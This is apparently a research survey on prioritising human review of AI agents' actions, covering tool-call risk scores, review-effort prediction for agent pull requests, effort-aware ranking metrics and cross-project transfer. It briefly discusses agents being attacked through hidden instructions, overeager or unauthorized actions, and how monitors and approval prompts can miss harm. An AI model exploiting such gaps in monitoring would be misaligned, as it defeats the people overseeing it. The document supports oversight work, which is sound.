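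Some limits should be kept out of the score, because several features that suggest low risk could otherwise outweigh one that should have blocked the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for fixed rules wherever a limit is not negotiable, such as a ban on sending personal data to outsiders without approval. The score then determines whether an action that the rules permit needs extra approval or logging.

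These features are plausible, but there is little evidence that they rank actions well. Zhang and colleagues tested a score that combines a tool's permissions and description with the wording of the request, the sensitivity of the call's arguments, the trustworthiness of earlier tool outputs and the history of the session. They made two sets of 450 artificial tool calls, ranked each set and counted the high-risk calls in the top 45. In one set, which had familiar kinds of misuse, 76 calls were high-risk. The top 45 included 9 of them, while random selection would find 7 or 8 on average. A score without the session's context did just as well.

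The other set consisted of attacks through instructions hidden in content the agent reads, a type missing from the training data. It had 164 high-risk calls, and the 45 calls ranked highest by the score with context included 25 of them, compared with about 16 for random selection and about 4 for the score without context. Context evidently helps against this kind of attack, but a reviewer using it would still find only about one and a half times as many high-risk calls as by picking at random.

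### Predicting which pull requests take the most effort

Rankings of agents' code changes seem to perform much better, although they predict something easier. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* covers 33,707 pull requests in 2,807 GitHub projects. Its data come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of work by five coding agents up to August 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests in the study.

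The target was whether a request would be "high cost", meaning in the top 20% by total number of reviews and comments. The main model used only what was available when the agent submitted the request:

- the number of lines added and deleted, the number of files changed and how evenly the edits were spread
- the length of the description, and whether it contained a plan (detected by phrases such as "steps:")
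- the programming language, the types of file and which agent wrote the request

The researchers fitted a model made of many small decision trees and tested it in several ways. The table compares its AUC on each test with that of a model that used only the total number of changed lines.

| Test | Full model | Size only |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 20% of requests, after training on the earlier 80% | 0.957 | 0.933 |
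| Repositories absent from training | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| An agent absent from training | above 0.95 | – |

Size accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on later requests, but for much less in unfamiliar repositories, where the other features become important. The score for size alone drops from 0.93 to 0.65 in those repositories. Unfamiliarity can hardly explain this drop, because a ranking by number of lines has almost nothing to learn from training data. The requests in that test must have been harder to rank by size. Some of the full model's drop to 0.83 may have the same cause, in which case the model transfers better than that score suggests.

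To see how the model handled unfamiliar agents, the researchers trained it on all the agents but one and tested it on the one left out. They report only that the AUC stayed above 0.95, without a figure for each agent. Taken at face value, this means that the model has more trouble with a new project than with a new agent. Separate figures would make that more convincing, because maintainers treated the agents so differently. They merged 42.9% of Codex's requests almost instantly, but only 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's.

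The researchers also checked whether the model did more than pick out big requests. They split the requests into four groups by size, and the AUC within each group was between 0.82 and 0.96. It was highest for requests of fewer than 51 lines, but costly requests were so rare in that group that they made up only 3.5% of the top-ranked fifth, or roughly 12 out of 340. Ranking by size alone would have found about 3.

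The main practical result is that the top-ranked 20% of requests included 69% of the high-effort ones. If 20 requests in 100 are high-effort, a maintainer who looks at the 20 with the highest scores will find about 14 of them, compared with 4 by random choice. But the model favours large requests, so reading the top 20% probably takes much more than 20% of the time needed to read them all.

More importantly, review effort does not measure harm. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the requests within a minute, which leaves no time for a careful review. A dangerous change among them would still count as low-effort. A model trained on such labels could learn to give low scores to changes that people accept without reading. The high-effort requests that the model missed were also worrying. Many were small and looked safe, but stalled because the agent could not deal with subjective feedback.

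### Whether agents' changes cause more bugs

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* comes closer to measuring harm, because it looks at faults. The researchers compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, drawn from the same popular Python projects and the same periods, and found that the agents' were less likely to introduce bugs. They identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash", then used SZZ to trace each fix to the change that introduced the bug.

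The difference is too small to matter much. The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. Agents did slightly better in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021), and even there the effect was negligible. If there were no real difference, four separate tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 8% of the time. Some bugs may also be missing from the last part, since the faults that Patel and colleagues collected typically took about three months to surface.

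The measurements are also rough. In an earlier evaluation, the version of SZZ that the researchers used had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.39, meaning that about six in ten of the changes it flagged had not introduced a bug. If these errors affect both groups equally, they make agents and people look more alike than they are.

Searching commit messages for keywords adds errors that may not affect both groups equally. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe a commit with a message starting "fix:" that only restyles 128 lines written by Devin. A keyword search would count it as a bug fix, and SZZ could then attribute a nonexistent bug to Devin. The researchers compared several ways of classifying commits against 618 hand-assigned labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their keyword rules scored 0.38,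 while language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agree. After correcting the language models' labels for known errors, they found that about one in four later modifications fixed a defect, whether the original code came from people, Devin or agents under closer human supervision.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* is more favourable to agents. It examined bug fixes made by people and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as expected from its share of commits. The method leaves out bugs that agents fixed, but that probably matters little, since Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that people make about 88% of the later modifications to agents' code. The figure may also be low because agents work on files that tend to need fewer repairs.

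So there is no good reason yet to score a code change as more likely to contain bugs just because an agent wrote it. Even if agents' code is as reliable as people's, agents could still be more likely to do something the user never authorized.

### Where labels for harmful actions could come from

A model that ranks actions by harm needs examples of harm, and bug fixes cannot provide them. Incident logs, like the one Meta's labels come from, are probably the most trustworthy alternative. OpenAI turned its incidents into tests and found that a model that did better on the tests also behaved more safely in deployment. But a log contains only what somebody noticed, and a risk model would learn to treat unnoticed cases as safe. The entries also go out of date, since the company will try to train the recorded behaviour out of its next model.

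Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, so users label those actions as they work. Each refusal comes from someone who knows what the task was. OpenAI's monitor creates a similar record when it pauses a session and the user decides whether to continue. Refusals are an imprecise sign of harm, though, because a user may have changed their mind or preferred another approach. Approvals are even less reliable, because the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe means that many "safe" labels would come from people who had stopped reading. These systems also ask only about actions that their designers already considered risky, so they collect no labels for dangers the designers overlooked.

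Red-teaming, in which testers try to make an agent misbehave, produces harmful examples on demand. The testers know what they were trying to make the agent do, so they can usually tell whether it did it. However, their examples reflect the attacks they thought of, and are probably more blatant than the mistakes an agent makes during ordinary work. A model trained on these examples may learn to recognize testers' attacks rather than ordinary mistakes.

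Synthetic cases are the easiest to produce. Zhang and colleagues used templates and a language model to rewrite a small set of starting cases into 3,000 tool calls. They kept all versions of each case together in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't score well by recognizing near-copies of cases it had trained on.

Their target scores are less convincing. Each score gives 65% of the weight to a decision to allow, escalate or block the call, and 35% to a formula that uses information such as the tool's permissions. The risk model uses some of the same information, so it is partly predicting a formula that resembles its own. This overlap seems to have had little effect on the comparison between methods, which came out much the same when the researchers used the decisions alone.

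Artificial cases also make harm look far too common. In the two test sets, 17% and 36% of calls were high-risk, whereas only 0.17% of the diffs in Meta's test caused an incident. A model's precision would therefore be much lower in real use than on the artificial calls. A team could train its model on the plentiful artificial cases and save the scarce real ones, such as Anthropic's small set of overeager actions, for testing.

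## Measuring a ranking by the work it costs

Items differ greatly in length, but tests of a ranking often count them as if each took the same time to inspect. In Columba, an open-source project, one change altered about 87,000 lines, or 13% of all the lines that developers changed over the period studied (Huang, Xia and Lo, *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, 2018). A reviewer with time to inspect a fifth of the changed lines would spend almost two-thirds of that time on this one change. Effort-aware metrics account for differences in length by measuring how many faults a reviewer who follows the ranking would find with a given amount of inspection work.

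### Why AUC and F1 can mislead

Suppose a reviewer has five agent transcripts to check. Inspecting all of them would take 4,000 units of work (such as tokens, lines or seconds), but the reviewer has a budget of 800.

| Transcript | Cost to inspect | Risk of a fault | Risk per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
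| 5 | 1,200 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Ranking by risk gives the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, while ranking by risk per unit gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. If transcripts 1 and 3 are faulty, there are six ways to pair a faulty transcript with a harmless one. Ranking by risk puts the faulty one higher in four of the six pairs, so its AUC is 0.67. Ranking by risk per unit does so in only three, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

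The reviewer would still be better off with the second ranking, which gives them time to finish transcripts 4, 3 and 2, one of which is faulty. A reviewer who starts with transcript 1 runs out of time 40% of the way through it.

F1, another common score, has the same weakness. It is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Suppose two monitors each flag ten transcripts and catch five of the ten harmful ones. Both have an F1 of 0.5, even if one monitor's flagged transcripts total 2,000 lines and the other's total 40,000.

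The logistic regression that Kamei and colleagues built caught 64% of faulty changes when there was no limit on how many it could flag. When they ranked changes by the same scores and stopped after 20% of the changed lines, they found only 5% of the faulty changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones. Choosing at random would have found about 20%. Large changes are more likely to be faulty, so they went to the top of the list and used up the line limit.

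### The cost-effectiveness curve

A cost-effectiveness curve shows how well a ranking performs for any amount of inspection work. To draw one, researchers go down the ranked list and plot a point after each item. The horizontal axis gives the share of inspection work done so far, and the vertical axis gives the share of faulty items found. A random order produces a diagonal line on average, since 20% of the work finds 20% of the faulty items. The best order takes the faulty items first, starting with the shortest, and the worst order is the reverse.

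The most common summary of the curve is Popt, which measures how close a ranking comes to the best order:

Popt = 1 − (area under best curve − area under this curve) / (area under best curve − area under worst curve)

Popt is 1 for the best order, 0 for the worst and about 0.5 for a random one. In the example, with straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.8375 for the best order and 0.1625 for the worst, a difference of 0.675. Ranking by risk gives an area of 0.40, which is 0.4375 below the best, so its Popt is 1 − 0.4375/0.675, or 0.35. Ranking by risk per unit gives an area of 0.75 and a Popt of 0.87.

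*Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) points out that Popt is hard to interpret, because a model with twice the Popt does not bring twice the benefit. Popt also counts performance at points that require more work than a busy reviewer will ever do, so Huang and colleagues calculate it over just the first 20% of the work as well.

An easier measure to understand is recall at 20% effort, the share of faulty items that a reviewer finds after doing 20% of the total work. The 20% figure comes from an old observation that about a fifth of a project's files contain about four-fifths of its defects, though Fu and Menzies concede in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* that there is nothing special about that number. When Kamei and colleagues tried effort levels from 10% to 90%, the first 10% gave the best return on effort in nine of their eleven projects.

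PofB20 is nearly the same measure. It is the proportion of bugs found with 20% of the effort when the reviewer ranks items by their probability of being faulty. Its normalised form, NPofB20, divides each probability by the item's size before ranking. *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca, 2025) reports both scores for eleven NASA projects, using the same kind of logistic regression throughout. With effort measured in lines of code, PofB20 averages 0.11, which is worse than a random order, and NPofB20 averages 0.36. Anyone comparing published scores therefore needs to know how the researchers ranked the items as well as which metric they used.

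The last measure, initial false alarms, counts the harmless items a reviewer opens before reaching the first faulty one. Huang and colleagues introduced it to defect prediction because earlier research had found that developers abandon a debugging tool if its first few suggestions are wrong. In one survey they cite, most practitioners would not accept a tool whose first ten suggestions were all false alarms.

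| Measure | Ranked by risk | Ranked by risk per unit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Popt | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Recall at 20% effort | 0% | 50% |
| Initial false alarms | 0 | 1 |

Even in this small example, the ranking that finds more faults within the budget starts with a false alarm. This is common, because short items take little work to check but are seldom faulty.

### Which item to inspect first

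Finding as many faults as possible is not quite the right goal, because some faults do far more damage than others and inspectors do not catch them all. The cost model in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) gives each defect its own loss and its own chance of slipping past an inspection, and adds the cost of checking each file. A rule for ranking agents' work needs similar quantities:

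- p, the probability that the item contains something harmful
- h, the size of the harm
- d, the chance that an inspection catches the harm in time to prevent it
- c, the cost of the inspection

An inspection prevents p × h × d of harm on average, so each unit of work prevents p × h × d / c. The reviewer should start with the item that has the highest ratio and work down.

To see why, suppose a reviewer spends a minute on an item where inspection prevents 2 units of expected harm per minute, while inspecting an unread item would prevent 5. Moving that minute to the unread item prevents 3 more units. The reviewer can repeat such swaps until the whole time budget is spent on the items where inspection prevents the most expected harm per minute, and no other plan prevents more harm.

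The argument assumes that reading part of an item brings a proportionate part of the benefit. If reviewers must finish whatever they start, the rule can leave part of the budget unused, but the loss is at most the value of the first item that does not fit. The argument also assumes that one inspection reveals nothing about other items. But finding a harmful action in one session is a reason to suspect the same agent's other sessions, so a team should update the scores after each discovery.

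In the five-transcript example, suppose at first that h and d are the same for every transcript. The rule then reduces to risk per unit of cost. Transcripts 4, 3 and 2 cost exactly 800 units together and contain 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.36 expected faults, out of 0.78 in all five. Ranking by risk alone spends the 800 units on the first 40% of transcript 1. If faults are spread evenly through it, that finds 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. (A reviewer who ranked by risk but skipped anything too long for the remaining budget would also read transcripts 2, 3 and 4, but only because transcripts 1 and 5 are each longer than the whole budget.)

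Suppose the agent in transcript 1 had access to the production database, so a fault by that agent would do ten times as much harm. The ratio for transcript 1 rises from 0.15 to 1.5 per 1,000 units, and the order becomes 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Any increase of more than fourfold would have moved it to the top. Reading 800 units of transcript 1 now prevents 0.4 × 0.30 × 10 = 1.2 units of expected harm, compared with 0.36 for the three short transcripts. If reading only part of the transcript is useless, the reviewer should ask for a larger budget.

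The usual metrics would rank these two plans in the wrong order because they count faults without weighting them by harm. The plan that prevents 1.2 units of harm would score 0.12, and the plan that prevents 0.36 would score 0.36. Kamei and colleagues state that they treat all defects as equally serious. That may be tolerable for ordinary bugs, but an agent's actions can range from misnaming a file to deleting a database.

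The chance of detection affects the ranking in the same way. If an inspector would catch only 30% of the harm in transcript 1 but all of the harm in the others, the ratio for transcript 1 falls to 0.45 and it drops to third place.

### Small errors in small probabilities

Dividing an item's predicted fault probability by its size helps a great deal on real data. Guo, Shepperd and Li (2024), in *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors*, compared ranking methods on 72 datasets with 16 learning methods, training on one project or version and testing on another. Ranking by probability alone found 15% of faulty items at 20% effort, while ranking by probability divided by size found 59%. But dividing by size also raised the average number of initial false alarms from about 2 to 13.

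Division also magnifies small errors. Guo and colleagues give the example of an item to which a model assigns a risk of 0.02 instead of 0.01. For most purposes that error is trivial, but it doubles the item's risk per line and can move it past a much longer item. Since most items are harmless, most predictions are close to zero, where such errors are easy to make. The researchers' remedy is to raise every probability slightly:

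adjusted p = 0.95 × p + 0.05

The two estimates become 0.069 and 0.0595, so the difference between them shrinks from twofold to 16%. This increased the average share of faulty items found from 58.7% to 60.5%.

The remedy would need recalibrating for agents, because serious harm is much rarer than ordinary bugs. Suppose one transcript has a risk of 0.001 and another has a risk of 0.01. The second is ten times as risky, but after the adjustment it counts as only 17% riskier, so the ranking would be little more than a sort by length.

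### Trained models against simple sorting

Dividing by size has a large effect on the ranking, and researchers have argued since 2016 about how much the trained risk model contributes.

The argument began with effort-aware linear regression (EALR), which Kamei and colleagues built after their plain probability ranking failed. EALR predicts faults per changed line. It is trained on a target of 1 divided by the number of changed lines for a faulty change, and 0 for a harmless one. Its inputs are their usual measures of each change, except the lines added and deleted, which are already in the target. With 20% of the effort, EALR found 28% of faulty changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% overall. That was far better than the probability ranking, but in Mozilla EALR did worse than a random order at every level of effort they tried.

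Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, then showed that many simple rankings that use no labels beat trained models. They ranked changes by each of twelve of the same measures, from the lowest value to the highest. The best ranking put changes to the shortest files first, on the theory that small files contain more defects for their size. In tests that trained models on earlier changes and evaluated them on later ones, this ranking found 43% of faulty changes with 20% of the effort, compared with 31% for EALR. The result suggested that labels and trained models were unnecessary for this task.

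Fu and Menzies reran the published code and got almost identical numbers, but drew a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues had averaged their results over six projects. When the projects were examined separately, about half of the twelve simple rankings found significantly fewer faulty changes than the best trained model, and in most projects only two or three found more. A team without labels would not know which of the twelve to use. Fu and Menzies therefore built OneWay, which tries each simple ranking on labelled past changes and keeps the best one. OneWay found 42% of faulty changes on average, nearly as many as the shortest-files ranking.

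Their objection is weaker than it looks, because a new team need not choose blindly among the twelve and could adopt the shortest-files ranking, which had already done well on six projects. Their precision results are more damaging. When a reviewer followed OneWay, only 19% of the changes they opened were faulty, compared with 46% for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Huang and colleagues traced the extra faults to the uneven sizes of changes. Most changes are small and a few are huge, so a reviewer who starts with short files can open a great many changes before using up 20% of the lines. The shortest-files ranking required reviewers to open 60% of all changes, while EALR required 33%. It also produced an average of 53 false alarms before the first faulty change, compared with one for EALR. In Mozilla, where 5% of changes were faulty, it produced 137, while a random order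 would average about 19.

Huang and colleagues also proposed an improved trained model, CBS+ (short for "classify before sorting"). A logistic regression divides changes into likely faulty and likely harmless. The reviewer works through the likely faulty group first, in order of risk per changed line, and moves to the other group only if budget remains. The table gives averages over the six projects, tested in date order with a budget of 20% of the lines.

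| Ranking | Faulty changes found | Changes opened | Opened changes that were faulty | Initial false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EALR | 31% | 33% | 20% | 1 |
| Shortest files first | 43% | 60% | 16% | 53 |
| CBS+ | 47% | 33% | 28% | 1 |
| Risk per changed line, without the two groups | 65% | 81% | 18% | 1 |
| Smallest changes first | 66% | 86% | 17% | 68 |

CBS+ found slightly more defects than the shortest-files ranking while opening about half as many changes, but its Popt was lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.71. CBS+ puts large, suspicious changes ahead of small ones that look harmless. This wastes effort in the middle of the list, long after a reviewer with a 20% budget has stopped. Over the first 20% of the work, CBS+ scored higher than the shortest-files ranking, at 0.43 compared with 0.33.

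The last two rows rank changes by risk per changed line and by size alone. Risk per changed line, which is the greedy rule with equal harm and perfect detection, found far more faulty changes than CBS+. Sorting by size, which requires no training, found just as many. The trained model's main benefit was reducing the initial false alarms from 68 to 1. Huang and colleagues consider both rankings impractical because a reviewer would have to open more than 80% of the changes.

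Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) reports that simple rankings can match or beat trained models on recall at 20% effort, but trained models do much better on F1 and initial false alarms. In tests by Guo and colleagues, sorting by size found 62.9% of faulty items with about 21 initial false alarms on average, while one of their best trained models found 63.7% with about 14.

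Someone supervising agents has more reason to want a trained model than a software team does. In the six projects, between 5% and 36% of changes were faulty. But if agents cause harm at the rate of incidents in Meta's test, about one item in 600, a reviewer checking items in random order would go through nearly 600 false alarms before finding the first real case. Checking the shortest items first would probably produce even more false alarms, since shorter items have fewer places for something to go wrong.

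### The cost of opening an item

These studies all measure effort in changed lines, as does *KG-Commit*, published in September 2026. By that measure, reviewing thirty changes of ten lines each takes as much effort as reviewing one change of 300 lines. Huang and colleagues asked 54 professional developers about a less extreme case, in which one reviewer checks 30 changes and another checks 10, with 300 changed lines in each group. Thirty-seven said the 30 changes would take substantially longer, 6 said both would take about the same time, and 11 said the 10 larger changes would take longer. Those who chose the 30 changes mentioned having to open new files, switch attention and look up the code around each edit. Those who disagreed mostly said that large changes are harder to understand.

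One improvement is to add a fixed amount of work for opening each item. Suppose that getting acquainted with a transcript takes 200 units, whatever its length. The work for transcript 4 triples from 100 to 300 units, while the work for transcript 2 rises only from 500 to 700. The three short transcripts at the top of the ranking then reverse order, from 4, 3, 2 to 2, 3, 4, even though the risk estimates have not changed.

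Lavazza and colleagues show the wider problem by recalculating the NASA scores with a different measure of effort. They replace the number of lines with McCabe complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code and had been linked to testing effort in earlier research. For the project PC3, the PofB20 of the same model with the same ranking rose from 0.12 to 0.39. The ranking therefore looked clearly worse than a random order when effort was measured in lines, and about twice as good as a random order when it was measured by complexity. The average score over the eleven projects rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

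The normalised scores were steadier on average, at 0.36 by lines and 0.38 by complexity, but the scores for individual projects still changed a lot. PC1 rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and PC5 fell from 0.59 to 0.49. Lavazza and colleagues also prove that two measures of effort can agree at every budget only if they are proportional. They conclude that the usual metrics are size-aware rather than effort-aware. Nobody timed the inspections, so the study does not establish which measure is closer to the time reviewers spend.

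### Ranking items as they arrive

In *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, Bludau and Pretschner (2024) argue that effort-aware evaluations ignore the order of events in software development and therefore overstate performance. Results from Huang and colleagues fit this criticism. CBS+ found 53% of faulty changes when they split the data at random, but 47% when they trained it on two months of changes, skipped two months and tested it on the next two.

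Even the test in date order is unrealistic, because it ranks two months of changes together. A reviewer would have to wait for the last change before knowing which to read first, whereas someone checking agents' actions as they happen has to decide about each one without seeing the rest. The greedy rule still helps if one day is much like the next. In the example, the last transcript that fits the budget has a ratio of 0.40 per 1,000 units. The reviewer could use that ratio as the next day's cut-off and inspect any transcript at or above it on arrival, raising the cut-off if the budget runs out early and lowering it if some is left over.

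Bludau and Pretschner propose requiring that reviewers still see 95% of the defective commits, then measuring how much work the model saves. On average, the model could correctly skip 46% of the harmless commits, which saved 20% of the avoidable effort. The skipped commits must have been mostly short, since they made up nearly half of the harmless commits but a much smaller share of the work. A 20% saving is modest compared with the headline results at 20% effort, but it may be closer to what a team can expect if it must catch nearly all defective commits.

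### What an inspection of an agent's work costs

Tokens are the natural unit for measuring a model's inspection work, but they are poor for comparing inspectors because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026) therefore counts bytes. In this experiment, one agent writes a codebase and others search it to answer questions about its design. The count includes new material that the searching agent requests or retrieves, but not earlier context that the system resends to the model. A team setting its own budget should include that repeated context if it pays for it.

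Lin compares effort only between codebases that the same model inspected for the same task. Inspecting models answered questions about several models' codebases almost perfectly, but the amount of reading differed, which suggests that the effort of inspection depends on a codebase's clarity as well as its length. This evidence is limited because models that saw only the questions answered 97% of them correctly, so much of the reading may have been unnecessary.

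Human time is harder to predict. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* found that information available at submission explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments and the time until a merge. The paper suggests that reviewers' availability and each team's habits matter a lot. Neither outcome directly measures working time, since a request can wait for days without anyone reading it. To get a usable value of c, a team would do better to record the minutes its own reviewers spend on each transcript, including the time they need to get back into an unfamiliar task.

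The choice of inspector can affect the cost far more than the length of the transcript does. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, a model reads a 50,000-token transcript for 15 cents. A person who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on it costs $10, about 67 times as much. A team that uses both needs separate values of c and d for each, because the two differ in cost and in what they catch.

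If the agent has to wait for approval before each risky command, the delay falls on its user rather than the reviewer, even when the command is harmless. Reviewing the transcripts overnight removes the wait and lets a reviewer read related sessions together, which reduces context switching. But overnight review lowers d, because some of the harm will already be done.

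## Why a risk model trained in one setting fails in another

A team that adopts a new agent has no record of which of the agent's actions turned out badly, so the first risk scores must come from a model trained on other data. Software teams have the same problem with every new project. They use cross-project prediction, which trains a model on projects with a long history of faults and then uses it to score the files or changes of a project with no such history. This often works poorly, and it has more chances to fail with agents because their models, tools and tasks change often.

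### The test with 622 pairs

The best-known test is *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009), which began with two web browsers. A model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer well, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A model trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, so it missed 96% of Firefox's defective parts. The two browsers do the same job and share their main programming languages, but this evidently wasn't enough for prediction to work in both directions.

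The researchers then collected 28 datasets from 12 systems, including parts of Windows, the SQL Server database and open-source projects such as Eclipse. They trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another for all 622 valid pairs, excluding those that would have used a later version of a system to predict an earlier one. Most of the features were proportions, such as lines added divided by total lines, which should have removed the most obvious differences in size. A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy (the share of items classified correctly) were all above 0.75. Only 21 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

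Similarity between projects was a weak guide to whether a model trained on one would work on the other. Models had higher accuracy when both projects came from the same domain, such as two browsers, but their precision and recall were not significantly different.

The 3.4% figure overstates how badly models transfer between projects, because the standard is very strict when faults are rare. If 44% of items are faulty, a model with a recall of 0.75 can wrongly flag almost 20% of the fault-free items and still reach a precision of 0.75. If 5% are faulty, it can wrongly flag only 1.3% of them. Even models trained and tested on the same project rarely meet the standard. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) found that such models met it for 13 of 86 software products, while at least one of 24 cross-project methods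 met it for 10. Nine of those 10 products had fewer than 100 files or classes, so chance may have contributed.

### Three causes of failure

In *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues (2015) trained a separate model on the code changes from each of 11 open-source projects and tested it on the other ten. The AUC ranged from 0.38 to 0.79 across these 110 pairs of projects, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 when they trained and tested on the same project.

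**Features can have different ranges in different projects.** One feature was the average length of the files that a change touches. Its median was 77 lines in Columba, an email program, and 2,524 in Gimp, an image editor. The models consisted of decision trees, which compare a feature with cut-offs such as 150 lines and can only learn cut-offs within the range of their training data. The highest value in Columba was 1,371, so more than half of Gimp's changes were above every cut-off that a model trained on Columba could learn, and the model could not use length to tell them apart. That model had an AUC of 0.47 on Gimp, slightly worse than guessing, whereas a model trained on Gimp had 0.79. The difference in file length is probably only part of the reason.

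**The same feature means something different in another project.** Bugzilla's model had an AUC of 0.38 on Maven, a tool for building software, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.62. A mismatch in feature ranges would normally make a ranking less accurate without reversing it, so some features probably predicted risk in the wrong direction. One of them may be the feature that records whether a change fixes a bug. Fixes made up 86% of changes in Bugzilla, where the label therefore does little to distinguish one change from another, but only 15% in Maven. Developers' beliefs about what causes defects also don't hold in every project. *How to GENERALize Across Many Software Projects* (Majumder, Krishna and Xia, 2019) cites a study of ten common beliefs in which only 24% of projects supported all ten.

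**The base rate is different.** A model trained on Gimp ranked changes about equally well in Mozilla (AUC 0.74) and in Rhino, a JavaScript engine (0.77). But when Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues flagged every change that scored above 0.5, 69% of the flagged changes in Rhino were faulty, compared with 10% in Mozilla. The main reason is that 44% of all changes in Rhino were faulty and only 5% in Mozilla. If Mozilla had had Rhino's base rate, just over 60% of its flagged changes would have been faulty at the same recall and false positive rate.

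A different base rate of faults does not change the order of the list, so a reviewer who starts at the top and stops when time runs out can still use the ranking, though there may be fewer faults to find. It does cause problems for anyone who relies on a fixed cut-off or reads the score as a probability.

### Choosing, aligning and pooling the training data

One repair is to train only on examples that resemble the new project. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues (2009) built a filter that works as follows:

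1. Convert the features to logarithms.
2. For each unlabelled item in the new project, find the ten items from other projects with the most similar features.
3. Put all of these together, keep one copy of any item that came up more than once, and train the model on the result.

A new project with 200 files would therefore get at most 2,000 training examples, however large the pool. A model trained on the filtered examples did better than one trained on the whole pool. The filter handles mismatched ranges by dropping files unlike any in the new project. It can't detect a change of meaning, because it matches files by their features and doesn't check their labels.

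Selecting training data by nearest neighbours also depends on clean data. Sun, Li and Sun (2018), in *An empirical study of public data quality problems*, examined the collection that most cross-project studies use. Of its 65 datasets, 52 contained identical entries and 28 contained entries with the same features but contradictory labels. Ten nearest neighbours may therefore be mostly copies of one example. Removing the duplicates and contradictions changed the results considerably for most of the affected datasets. Agents' transcripts would need similar cleaning because they contain the same few commands thousands of times.

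Another fix keeps all the examples but shifts their feature values to match the new project. In the simplest version, by Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu (2009), a program takes the logarithm of every value and moves one project's values up or down until the two projects' medians agree. For file length in Columba and Gimp, that means adding about 3.5 to each of Columba's logarithms, roughly the same as multiplying the lengths by 32, so that a typical Columba file counts as a typical Gimp file.

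TCA+, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2013, aligns all the features together. It first compares how spread out the two datasets are to choose how to rescale them. It then looks for combinations of features on which the two projects' data look alike but individual items still differ, and trains an ordinary model on those combinations using the old project's labels. TCA+ improved predictions significantly on eight open-source projects, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the amount of data. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) reports that the method underlying TCA+ did not finish within 48 hours on a dataset of 17,681 items, even with 64 processor cores, and a busy agent could produce that many actions in a few days.

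Alignment can also hide real danger. Suppose a new agent typically changes ten times as many records per action as the old one. After alignment, its typical action looks as risky as the old agent's, though a mistake would do far more damage. Alignment may still preserve the risk ranking among the new agent's actions, but it would make comparisons between the two agents unreliable.

The third repair is to pool many projects and hope that their peculiarities cancel out. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues merged the data from ten projects, trained one model on it and tested the model on an eleventh. It reached 85% to 96% of the AUC of a model trained on the project itself. Averaging the scores of ten separate models did about as well, reaching 85% to 99%. Giving more weight to similar projects did not help significantly, so they recommend simply merging the data.

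Those percentages slightly overstate how well pooling works, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A pooled model with an AUC of 0.70 has 88% of the AUC of a local model with 0.80, but only two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Still, pooling avoided results as poor as the 0.38 for Bugzilla and Maven. A company with records from several agents should probably train on all of them before it looks for the one most like its new agent.

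No single repair works best for every project. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Project Defect Prediction With Meta-Learning* (Porto, Minku and colleagues, 2018) compared 31 combinations of repair and learning method on 47 versions of 15 projects. Four combinations stood out, but the best of the four varied by project. The researchers then trained another model to choose among them. It picked the best combination more often than any fixed choice did, but its AUC was not significantly higher than that of the best single combination.

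### Whether the repairs beat a simple sort

The benchmark by Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski ranked the 24 methods by several measures of accuracy. Yuming Zhou noticed that some methods with better average scores had worse ranks, and Herbold's team traced this to a mistake in their statistics. In their *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017), the median shift by Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu still ranked first. Only six methods beat a model trained on the untreated pool, and seventeen did worse.

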